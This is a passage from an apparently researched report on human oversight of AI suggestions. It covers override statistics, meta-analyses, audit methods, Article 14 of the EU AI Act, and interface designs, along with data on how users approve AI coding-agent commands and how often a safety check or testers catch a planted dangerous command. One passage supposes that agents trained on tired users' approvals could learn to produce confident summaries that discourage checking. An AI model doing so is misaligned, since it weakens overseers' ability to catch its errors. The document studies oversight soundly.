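| Right | 3,367 | 2,512 (75%) |
| Wrong, like the AI's | 2,701 | 316 (12%) |

Clinicians usually rejected the AI's error when their own first answer was right, but they rarely corrected an error they shared with the AI. They corrected 316 shared errors, nearly all in two of the endoscopy sets. In the other five sets, they corrected only 19 of 1,096. About three-quarters of the AI errors that reached a final decision were ones the clinician had already made.

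The overlap was larger than chance would produce. Clinicians' first answers were wrong in 45% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% of the cases where it was right. The difference went the same way in all seven sets, although it was tiny for the spinal X-rays. However, five of the seven sets used a simulated AI, so the overlap in those sets partly reflects which errors the researchers chose to show. The largest set, on bowel lesions, used a real AI, and the figures for that set were 48% and 14%.

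### Correct and mistaken overrides

Campagner and colleagues also worked out when a clinician and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call synergy. If the clinician never changes an answer that she and the AI share, the pair beats the AI only when her correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones, because each correct override gains a case compared with copying the AI and each mistaken one loses a case. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the clinician alone only when she switches to the AI's answer correctly more often than mistakenly.

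In three of the seven sets, clinicians working with the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

Their own counts suggest instead that clinicians in these four sets lost accuracy mostly by holding on to their own errors. When the AI was wrong and they had started with the right answer, they kept it in 86% of cases, compared with 64% in the bowel-lesion set, where the pair did beat both clinician and AI. But when the AI was right and they had started with a wrong answer, they kept it in 66% of cases, compared with 23% in the bowel-lesion set. Across the four sets, they made 1,019 correct overrides and 1,339 mistaken ones.

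These clinicians were still selective when they disagreed with the AI, adopting 34% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. That wasn't enough to improve on the AI's answers, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. An operator can be better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad and still make the machine's output worse.

### Against the better of the two

Results like these are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval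 −0.39 to −0.07).

Human-AI combinations outperformed both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

In one research team's experiments, people worked with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, someone who knows birds would be a useful check on the AI, but someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones would have little basis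 for overruling it.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. One possible reason is that people can keep part of a suggestion when they create something but not when they choose between two options, though the analysis doesn't show whether this explains the difference. The researchers suggest instead that creative work often includes routine parts that the AI does well.

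Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one job. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

Another objection is that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn which of the machine's suggestions tend to be wrong, because they were never told the right answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants in a typical study worked through 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

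Combinations did somewhat better in the studies with feedback (g = 0.12) than in those without (g = −0.17), but the evidence for a difference is tentative. The evidence was stronger among studies in which the AI explained its suggestions (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Many operators also work without timely feedback. For example, a doctor who sends a reply with a missing warning may never hear what happened to the patient.

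Studies in health care have had similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, who found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, which pooled 23 studies, clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. With AI, they also correctly cleared more of the patients who didn't have cancer, although the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

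Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate today's chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The agents may have missed or misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the two analyses have almost no studies in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the findings hold.

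The second result is based on far less evidence than the first. Of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis, only 171 came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The rest cannot show whether people improved the AI's output or made it worse.

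## What edits and overrides reveal about human oversight

Software can record whether operators accept, edit or reject each machine suggestion, and an organisation might treat these records as evidence that people are overseeing the machine. It is most likely to look at the override rate, the share of suggestions that operators reject. This rate doesn't show whether they rejected the faulty ones.

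### Two doctors with the same override rate

Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ruth, each receive 1,000 machine-written draft replies to patients, of which 100 contain a serious error. For simplicity, each doctor either sends a draft unchanged or discards it and writes her own.

| | Anna | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts sent, of 900 | 540 (60%) | 590 (66%) |
| Faulty drafts sent, of 100 | 60 (60%) | 10 (10%) |
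| Selectivity | 0 points | 56 points |
| Override rate | 40% | 40% |

Ruth caught 90 of the 100 errors, while Anna did no better than she would have by discarding 40% of the drafts at random. With an override rate of 40%, selectivity can range from −44 points, if all the faulty drafts were among the 600 sent, to 67 points, if none were.

The rate is more informative when it is lower than the share of faulty suggestions. A doctor who discards only 30 of these drafts can't have caught more than 30 of the 100 errors. But the clinic can conclude this only if it knows roughly how many drafts are faulty. If only ten were, her 30 discards could include them all.

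Looking only at the discarded drafts would also mislead the clinic. Of the 400 that Ruth discarded, 310 were sound, so a manager might tell her to trust the machine more. The clinic can see her skill only if it also checks the drafts she sent. About 23% of her discarded drafts were faulty, compared with 2% of those she sent, while for Anna both figures are 10%.

### Why single records mislead

An accepted suggestion may reflect independent agreement or an automatic click. If a doctor and a machine are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same answer 82% of the time. A doctor who never looked at the suggestions could therefore have an acceptance rate of 82%.

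An edit may change only a draft's tone. In the simulation with planted errors, physicians edited some drafts and sent them with the errors still in them.

Operators may reject sound suggestions. A doctor who rejects AI-written text may have found a mistake, but she may also have already phoned the patient or dislike machine-written text. Asking for her reason helps only if she gives the real one, and busy people may pick the first reason on the menu.

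### Audits that can tell the difference

Recording the operator's judgement before she sees the suggestion is one way to tell agreement from deference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, partly because the records can be analysed later. It takes time, so a clinic might do it for only a sample of messages. The doctor could just note whether the patient should come in today, come in later or stay at home, without writing a full reply first.

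Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether people catch them. The clinic then knows which drafts are faulty, but it needs many planted errors to measure one person. If a doctor catches five out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. At one planted error per 100 drafts, she would have to handle 10,000 drafts to see 100 planted errors. The clinic could pool the results of several doctors, but then it wouldn't know each doctor's catch rate. It would also have to keep any planted errors the doctors missed from reaching patients.

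Outcomes can show whether overrides helped, though some are hard to interpret. In sales forecasting, the software's original figure stays on file, so the company can later compare it with actual sales. But a doctor who sees a patient today instead of in two weeks never learns what would have happened if the patient had waited. In such cases, an independent reviewer could assess the AI's draft, preferably without knowing what the doctor did with it.

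Some warning signs can be tracked without extra work from the operator. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether people spend less time reviewing while approving just as much, whether they disagree less over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. A fall in disagreement may also mean that the machine has improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior just to meet the measure. If a clinic required its doctors to override at least 5% of drafts, they would probably do so whether or not they read the drafts more carefully.

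None of these methods covers suggestions that software filters out before anyone sees them. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) address this problem for security alerts on submarines in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*. Their proposed system would handle some alerts by itself when the crew is busy. It would record each of these alerts for later audit and regularly require a person to review a sample. They have not yet tested it.

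### Why one measurement isn't enough

Even a good audit describes only the period it covers, because people change as they get used to a machine. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define separate effects for first use, repeated use and losing access. Suppose, for illustration, that four groups of doctors judge similar cases in the same week:

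| Past experience with the AI | AI available this week? | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 70% |
| None | Yes | 80% |
| A year of use | Yes | 74% |
| A year of use | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the ten-point gain when doctors first get the AI. The habituation effect is the change in their performance with the AI after a year of use, here a loss of six points. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of four points over never having had the AI. The skilling effect is the difference between doctors who have just lost the AI and doctors who never had it. Here it is −4 points, which would suggest that the first group's own skills have declined.

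A one-off experiment would show the ten-point gain but not the later effects of habituation. Habituation can also help, for example if people need practice to learn which suggestions to distrust. In that case, a one-off experiment would make the AI look worse than it is.

Many trials instead decide at random for each case whether to show the doctor the AI's answer. This doesn't solve the problem, because the same doctors supply both sets of results. If they see the AI's answer in half their cases, and this produces half of each long-term change, they will be right 77% of the time with the AI and 68% without it. The trial would report a gain of nine points, but the long-term gain from having the AI for every case is four points.

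Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the AI throughout the study, giving others no AI, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. They assume a fixed algorithm that recommends a single answer, so their framework would need to be extended to cover edited text or a model that changes every few months. A decline could mean that doctors had begun to accept everything or to ignore everything, so Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing them to learn the cause.

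### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these questions into legal ones. Article 14 says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the organisation that uses it. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

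- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

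*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when the high-risk rules apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives August 2028 as the end of the main roll-out. The consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

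Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming automation bias in the law. Awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and the causes of automation bias are often outside the provider's control. A provider can warn recruiters about over-reliance, but the recruiters' employer decides whether they have one minute or ten for each applicant. Article 14 of the Act also doesn't mention algorithm aversion.

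### Whether an edited output satisfies the duty

Suppose hiring software ranks applicants and drafts a note on each. A recruiter rewords every note but keeps the ranking. Her edits show that she could change the notes, but not that she understood the ranking, thought about whether to follow it, or had the authority to change it.

Article 14 doesn't require her to change anything, either. If she compared the ranking with the applications and found it sound, she may have overseen the system well without leaving an edit in the log. So an edit seems neither necessary nor sufficient to satisfy the duty, which mainly concerns what the system enables people to do.

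Planted errors would be better evidence. If trained recruiters with a normal workload missed nearly all of them, the provider would struggle to argue that people could effectively oversee the system. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and this reading of it is untested because the rules don't yet apply.

### The case against oversight mandates

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

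If any human involvement is enough to avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions, an agency can add someone who approves everything. The UK's data protection regulator has said that the EU's restriction still applies when a person only rubber-stamps the decision. But Green found that none of the policies calling for meaningful input defined that term precisely.

Green's main objection is that people given real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green does cite one counter-example, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode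 many of an algorithm's errors.

The requirement can also make a poor algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about the algorithm's errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

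I find the second part of Green's argument stronger than the first. He says people are typically wrong about when to depart from algorithms, but most of Ruth's overrides were also wrong, and she still caught 90% of the errors. When faults are rare, even a good overseer will reject many sound suggestions. The racial disparities are harder to defend because they suggest that judges' overrides introduced new errors.

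*Keeping an Eye on AI* cites Green and answers part of his case, but it is not a rebuttal. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. At a minimum, that can mean taking over when a system fails. Detecting the system's errors is more demanding, and the most demanding form is for the person and machine together to achieve better results than either would alone. A person who doesn't improve results in this way may still prevent a rare disaster.

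Gaube and colleagues also look beyond the individual decision, distinguishing people who correct single outputs from those who study patterns and redesign the system and those who enforce rules. Their position is closer to Green's than it looks, because Green uses "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment of a decision. If a hundred recruiters keep correcting the same mistake, a developer can see the pattern and fix the software, even though no single recruiter has seen it.

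But less harm doesn't prove that anyone exercised judgement. Suppose a faulty reply takes the clinic 200 minutes to put right and discarding a sound draft wastes ten. Compared with sending every draft, Anna's discards save 8,000 minutes and waste 3,600, assuming that her own replies contain no errors. Discarding the same number of drafts at random would have saved just as much. To credit her oversight for the savings, the clinic would have to compare her results with those of someone who discards as many drafts without reading them.

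### Who answers for a mixed output

Green argues that oversight requirements let vendors and agencies shift blame onto front-line staff. This is a particular risk when a person has edited the machine's work, because her name is on the result and the log records that she handled it.

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a bad outcome only if she helped to cause it and understood enough about the situation. Suppose a doctor softens the tone of an AI-drafted message but sends it with a wrong dose. She helped to cause the resulting harm, but whether she could have known better depends on whether she had the patient's record and enough time to check it. If the clinic gave her 50 seconds per message, its managers share the responsibility, and so may a developer who knew that the system often got doses wrong. She would bear much more responsibility if she had changed a correct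 dose to a wrong one, but a clinic that gave her no time to check could still share some of it.

People's own sense of responsibility also depends on having a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. An AI system greyed out options it classified as unsafe, leaving some people with six and others with four, two or only one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

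People given one option felt less responsible afterwards than those given two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. They also felt less knowledgeable and less like a cause of what happened. They could have refused the single option, but that wouldn't have saved the drone, and participants across the four groups rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions.

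Restricting people to one option, which left them no real choice, also made their decisions more accurate, while cutting six options to four or two did not. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases. Their participants were not drone experts and nobody could get hurt, so feelings of responsibility may differ at work. Someone who feels less responsible may also still be just as responsible, and an employer might blame them for the decision.

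### When the machine acts

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Suppose a developer's agent is about to delete a folder of old customer records, and she would rather archive this year's records first. If the agent had suggested a script instead of acting, she could have changed a line of it. But an approval prompt may let her answer only yes or no. She can refuse and explain what she wants, but this interrupts the work, and she first has to notice the problem in one of perhaps hundreds of prompts.

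Anthropic, an AI company, has published data on how people handle these decisions in its coding agent, Claude Code. The figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and an earlier analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A "turn" is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| What users did | How often |
|---|---|
| Approved a single action | 97% of prompts |
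| Rejected a single action | 3% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan | 39% of plans |
| Interrupted the agent, as new users | 5% of turns |
| Interrupted the agent, as experienced users | about 9% of turns |

The 97% approval rate could be appropriate if nearly all the commands were safe. But people object far more often to plans than to commands, perhaps because a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve and is easier to revise. In the earlier data, an AI model classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and another 5% as changing the requirements. So users still adapt the agent's work through their instructions, and a log of approvals would not show this.

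Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets the combination as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who approve each step have less reason to interrupt, and those who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who give up. The agent's pauses can also give people more than a yes-or-no choice. When it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asking for approval or confirmation in 11%.

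To test whether people catch dangerous commands before approving them, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though testers who saw the command late may have differed in other ways.

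Anthropic's automated check, "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Still, the testers' low catch rate is strong evidence against counting each click as an act of oversight.

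Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with use, because as an agent does more of the work, people get less practice at it and become less able to judge what the agent is doing. They call for agents and workplaces designed around the limits of human attention.

One objection is that the decline is exaggerated and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that evaluating search results is different from authorising an agent's actions when its plan is already under way. They also think agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Their evidence for lasting decline is weaker than their evidence for fatigue, since it relies partly on users' own reports and early brain-activity research. The rise in interruptions also suggests that some users adapt.

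Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that both are necessary, but point out that tired reviewers stop reading and questioning them. Better tools also can't help a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the work.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers train AI systems to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this is possible, and that some of the training relies on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training could teach agents to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

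## Designs that help people adapt the right suggestions

Only 14% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command when prompted to approve it. Designers can try to improve this by changing what operators see and when they see it. A good design should make operators more selective without requiring more effort than the job allows, and operators should be willing to keep using it.

Two designs described earlier partly help people adapt the right suggestions. Telling people what information the machine uses helped them depart from its advice in the right cases. Controllers accepted more advisories when these matched their own style, although such advisories can repeat a controller's mistakes. Other designs are meant to make people think harder, or they change what the machine suggests.

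### Making people think before they accept

Doctors sometimes use checklists or short pauses to catch diagnoses they have made too quickly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such measures "cognitive forcing functions" and tests three for use with AI, though not checklists. In the experiment, 199 people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it targeted the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

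The ordinary displays showed the suggestion immediately. With the forcing designs, people first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds, depending on the design. These designs were meant to get people to think about the meal themselves and then compare the AI's reasons with their own.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Ordinary displays | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
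| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy barely changed, probably because people also followed fewer correct ones. The averages imply that they followed about 72% of the AI's correct suggestions with the ordinary displays and 67% with the forcing designs. On this rough calculation, selectivity rose from about 8 points to 19. Even with the forcing designs, people did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who worked without it.

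Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that worked best, but people rated the forcing designs significantly worse than the ordinary displays only on complexity (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Difficulty ratings were almost identical, and the small differences in trust and preference could be chance. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that forced reflection put people off, since someone who trusts an AI more will probably follow more of its mistakes with any design.

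The designs may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, they improved people's complete answers, which covered both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, only among people who enjoy demanding mental work. People improved by a similar amount at choosing the ingredient to remove, whether or not they enjoyed such work.

### Asking for a written reason

A person can wait 30 seconds without thinking about the suggestion, but if she has to write a reason for accepting it, she must come up with at least some reason. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal and took about 12 on average. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then suggested eight revisions. The researchers had instructed it to make four sound and four flawed. The flawed ones offered an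 invented theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
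| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Selectivity | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who did not accept all eight | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Writing reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, which could easily be chance, but it showed no sign of falling, as it would if people had become more suspicious of all suggestions. This is a better result than in the meal experiment, where people seem to have accepted fewer correct suggestions too.

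Requiring more clicks did not have the same effect. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did, compared with 31% who accepted everything when each suggestion had its own buttons.

Many of the students' reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "extra evidence always nice", and some gave the same few words for several suggestions. Others rejected a flawed suggestion without noticing what was wrong with it. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, 24 said it conflicted with their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true. The others might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

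The experiment can't show whether the benefit came from writing a reason or just from spending longer on the decision. Tao and colleagues suggest comparing the written reason with an equally long writing task that doesn't involve judging the suggestion. They also didn't check whether the revised proposals were better, or report whether students would accept the requirement outside a class.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often suggestions are flawed. Students who didn't accept everything took about three minutes longer when they had to give reasons, and the requirement prevented roughly one flawed acceptance per student. But half of the suggestions they saw were flawed, far more than usual. If one in 20 were flawed and people otherwise behaved the same way, preventing one flawed acceptance would take about half an hour of extra work. A clinic could hardly spare the time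 to give reasons for every message, but it might for the few drafts that change a patient's medication.

### Evidence instead of an answer

"Evaluative AI", which Miller proposed in 2023, shows operators the most plausible options and the evidence for and against each. It doesn't recommend one, partly so that operators have no answer to copy. For example, a doctor might see that two diseases fit the symptoms, with the test results that support or count against each. She decides which options to explore and when. Miller bases the idea on research suggesting that people first narrow the options by intuition and then look for the pros and cons of those that remain.

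Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested giving people evidence without a recommendation. In October 2024, 375 people in Germany each read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as age, education and whether the person worked part-time, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. A control group had no AI. Other groups saw a statistical model's probability, its evidence or both. In the evaluative AI group, participants could press one button for evidence that the income was above the median and another for evidence that it was below.

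Kornowicz scored the estimates by their squared error, known as the Brier score. If someone estimates a 70% chance that a person earns more than the median, and that person does, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| What participants saw | Average score | Seconds per estimate | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
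| Probability only | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Probability and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |

The group using evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People in this group took significantly longer than those who worked without AI or saw only a probability. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, though an extra ten seconds on each of four estimates may be too little to affect their answers to a questionnaire at the end.

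Participants used the evidence less than they should have in theory. Of the 91 participants in the evaluative AI group, 57 (63%) opened both sides of the evidence for all four people. The group also seemed to think less about the facts than participants without AI did. When describing how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts, compared with 3.1 for those without AI. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the AI, even though it never gave them an answer.

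An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, in 2024, had the opposite result. Showing evidence without a recommendation improved decisions about house prices and didn't slow people down. But those participants had only six facts to consider, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start. Evidence may help when there is little of it and people don't have to ask for it. Neither experiment tested selectivity directly, since participants had no suggestion to accept or reject.

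Power-grid operators already use a tool built on the same idea. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. When a line is overloaded, operators usually search for a remedy by hand, using experience and simulations. GridOptions weighs several goals at once to find a range of good but different solutions, then gives the operator evidence for and against them.

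Suppose one option is to reroute power through a second line and another is to have a power station produce less. Rerouting is cheaper, but the operator has information the system lacks: a repair crew is about to switch off the second line. If the system recommended only rerouting, she would have to reject the advice and start again. Seeing both options lets her use what she knows to choose between them.

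Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they give no measurements. Several of them work for grid operators, so they are well placed to judge whether a tool is practical, but their judgment doesn't replace a comparison with operators who work without the tool. A control room does use it, which is some evidence that operators tolerate it.

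### Fewer suggestions

Every suggestion takes effort to assess, so a machine could save the operator some work by staying silent when it has little to offer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a machine. The 455 people in their analysis made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. For each one, they chose an option, read the AI's message and could then change their choice.

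One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help. For two of the decisions between the third and the sixth, this group saw only "No advice available". Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

A real system would withhold its weaker advice, so the advice it did give would be better on average, and people might follow more of it for that reason alone. To rule this out, the researchers used only good advice and chose at random which pieces to withhold. Any difference between the groups would then come from how people responded to an AI that sometimes gives no advice.

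The response depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 38% with constant advice and 53% with selective advice. Among the rest, it was 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the second group was about three times as large, the two effects almost cancel out in the overall average.

Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted recommendations when their own first answer was poor. In those cases, experts with constant advice accepted 57% of recommendations early on and 41% later, while those with selective advice went from 61% to 67%. The experts with selective advice also reported less mental burden (2.1 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale). The other participants reported the same burden either way.

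Lower burden may explain only a small part of the experts' greater acceptance, although Wolczynski and colleagues argue that it explains the difference. By their own estimate, it accounts for 2.3 of about 15 percentage points. They also measured burden after the last decision, so accepting the advice may itself have made the task feel easier.

Since all the advice was sound, the experiment can't show whether people became more selective. They could be just as willing to follow faulty advice. Suppose an AI has 80 sound suggestions and 20 faulty ones for a self-rated expert. She follows 38% of both kinds if she sees them all, and 53% of both kinds if the AI withholds 20:

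| What the AI shows | Sound suggestions followed | Faulty suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 | 8 |
| 80, after withholding 10 sound and 10 faulty | 37 | 5 |
| 80, after withholding 20 at random | 34 | 8 |

The benefit of withholding suggestions depends on how well the AI detects its own faulty ones. If it detects them reasonably well, the expert uses more of the sound suggestions and fewer of the faulty ones, although she can't tell them apart herself. If it withholds suggestions at random, she follows about as many faulty ones as before, because she sees fewer suggestions but accepts a larger share of them.

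### Suggestions built for partial use

Designers can also plan for people to follow only part of a suggestion. Suppose a shop manager usually orders 100 coats at £50 each and sells them all for £100 each. At £80, she could sell 200. Unsold coats are worth nothing. A program recommends ordering 200 coats and cutting the price to £80.

| What she does | Coats sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 100 | £5,000 |
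| Both parts | 200 | £6,000 |
| Orders 200 but keeps the price at £100 | 100 | £0 |
| Cuts the price to £80 but orders 100 | 100 | £3,000 |

The full plan is the most profitable, but following either part alone is less profitable than ignoring the plan. If the manager has a 50% chance of following each part, independently of the other, her average profit is £3,500. The plan beats her usual practice only if she follows each part more than 87.5% of the time.

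Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, analyse this problem for decisions made in sequence. In their model, a person follows the machine's advice at each step with a certain probability and otherwise does what she usually does:

actual behaviour = adherence × recommended behaviour + (1 − adherence) × usual behaviour

Most software looks for the plan that would be best if people always followed it (an adherence of 1). Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead look for the advice that gives the best results after people mix it with their own usual decisions.

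The two can differ because advice may lead people into unfamiliar situations. For example, a doctor might start a recommended new treatment but manage it according to old habits that don't suit it. In one numerical example, usual practice yields 0.5 points, while the machine's plan yields 0.55 if the person follows it completely but only 0.275 if she follows it half the time. The plan beats usual practice only if she follows it more than 95% of the time, and the researchers prove that in other cases the loss can be arbitrarily large.

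When adherence is low, the best advice may be to carry on as usual. Their method can always recommend this, so its advice can't do worse than usual practice as long as the model is right. The shop could also offer the two parts as a single choice. A manager who accepts the whole plan half the time and otherwise ignores it makes an average of £5,500. But she could no longer correct just one part, which would matter if the program were right about demand and wrong about the price.

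Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tried a simpler version of the idea in its warehouses. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Sun and colleagues changed the software's suggested box sizes for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule it. Workers departed from the suggestions 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

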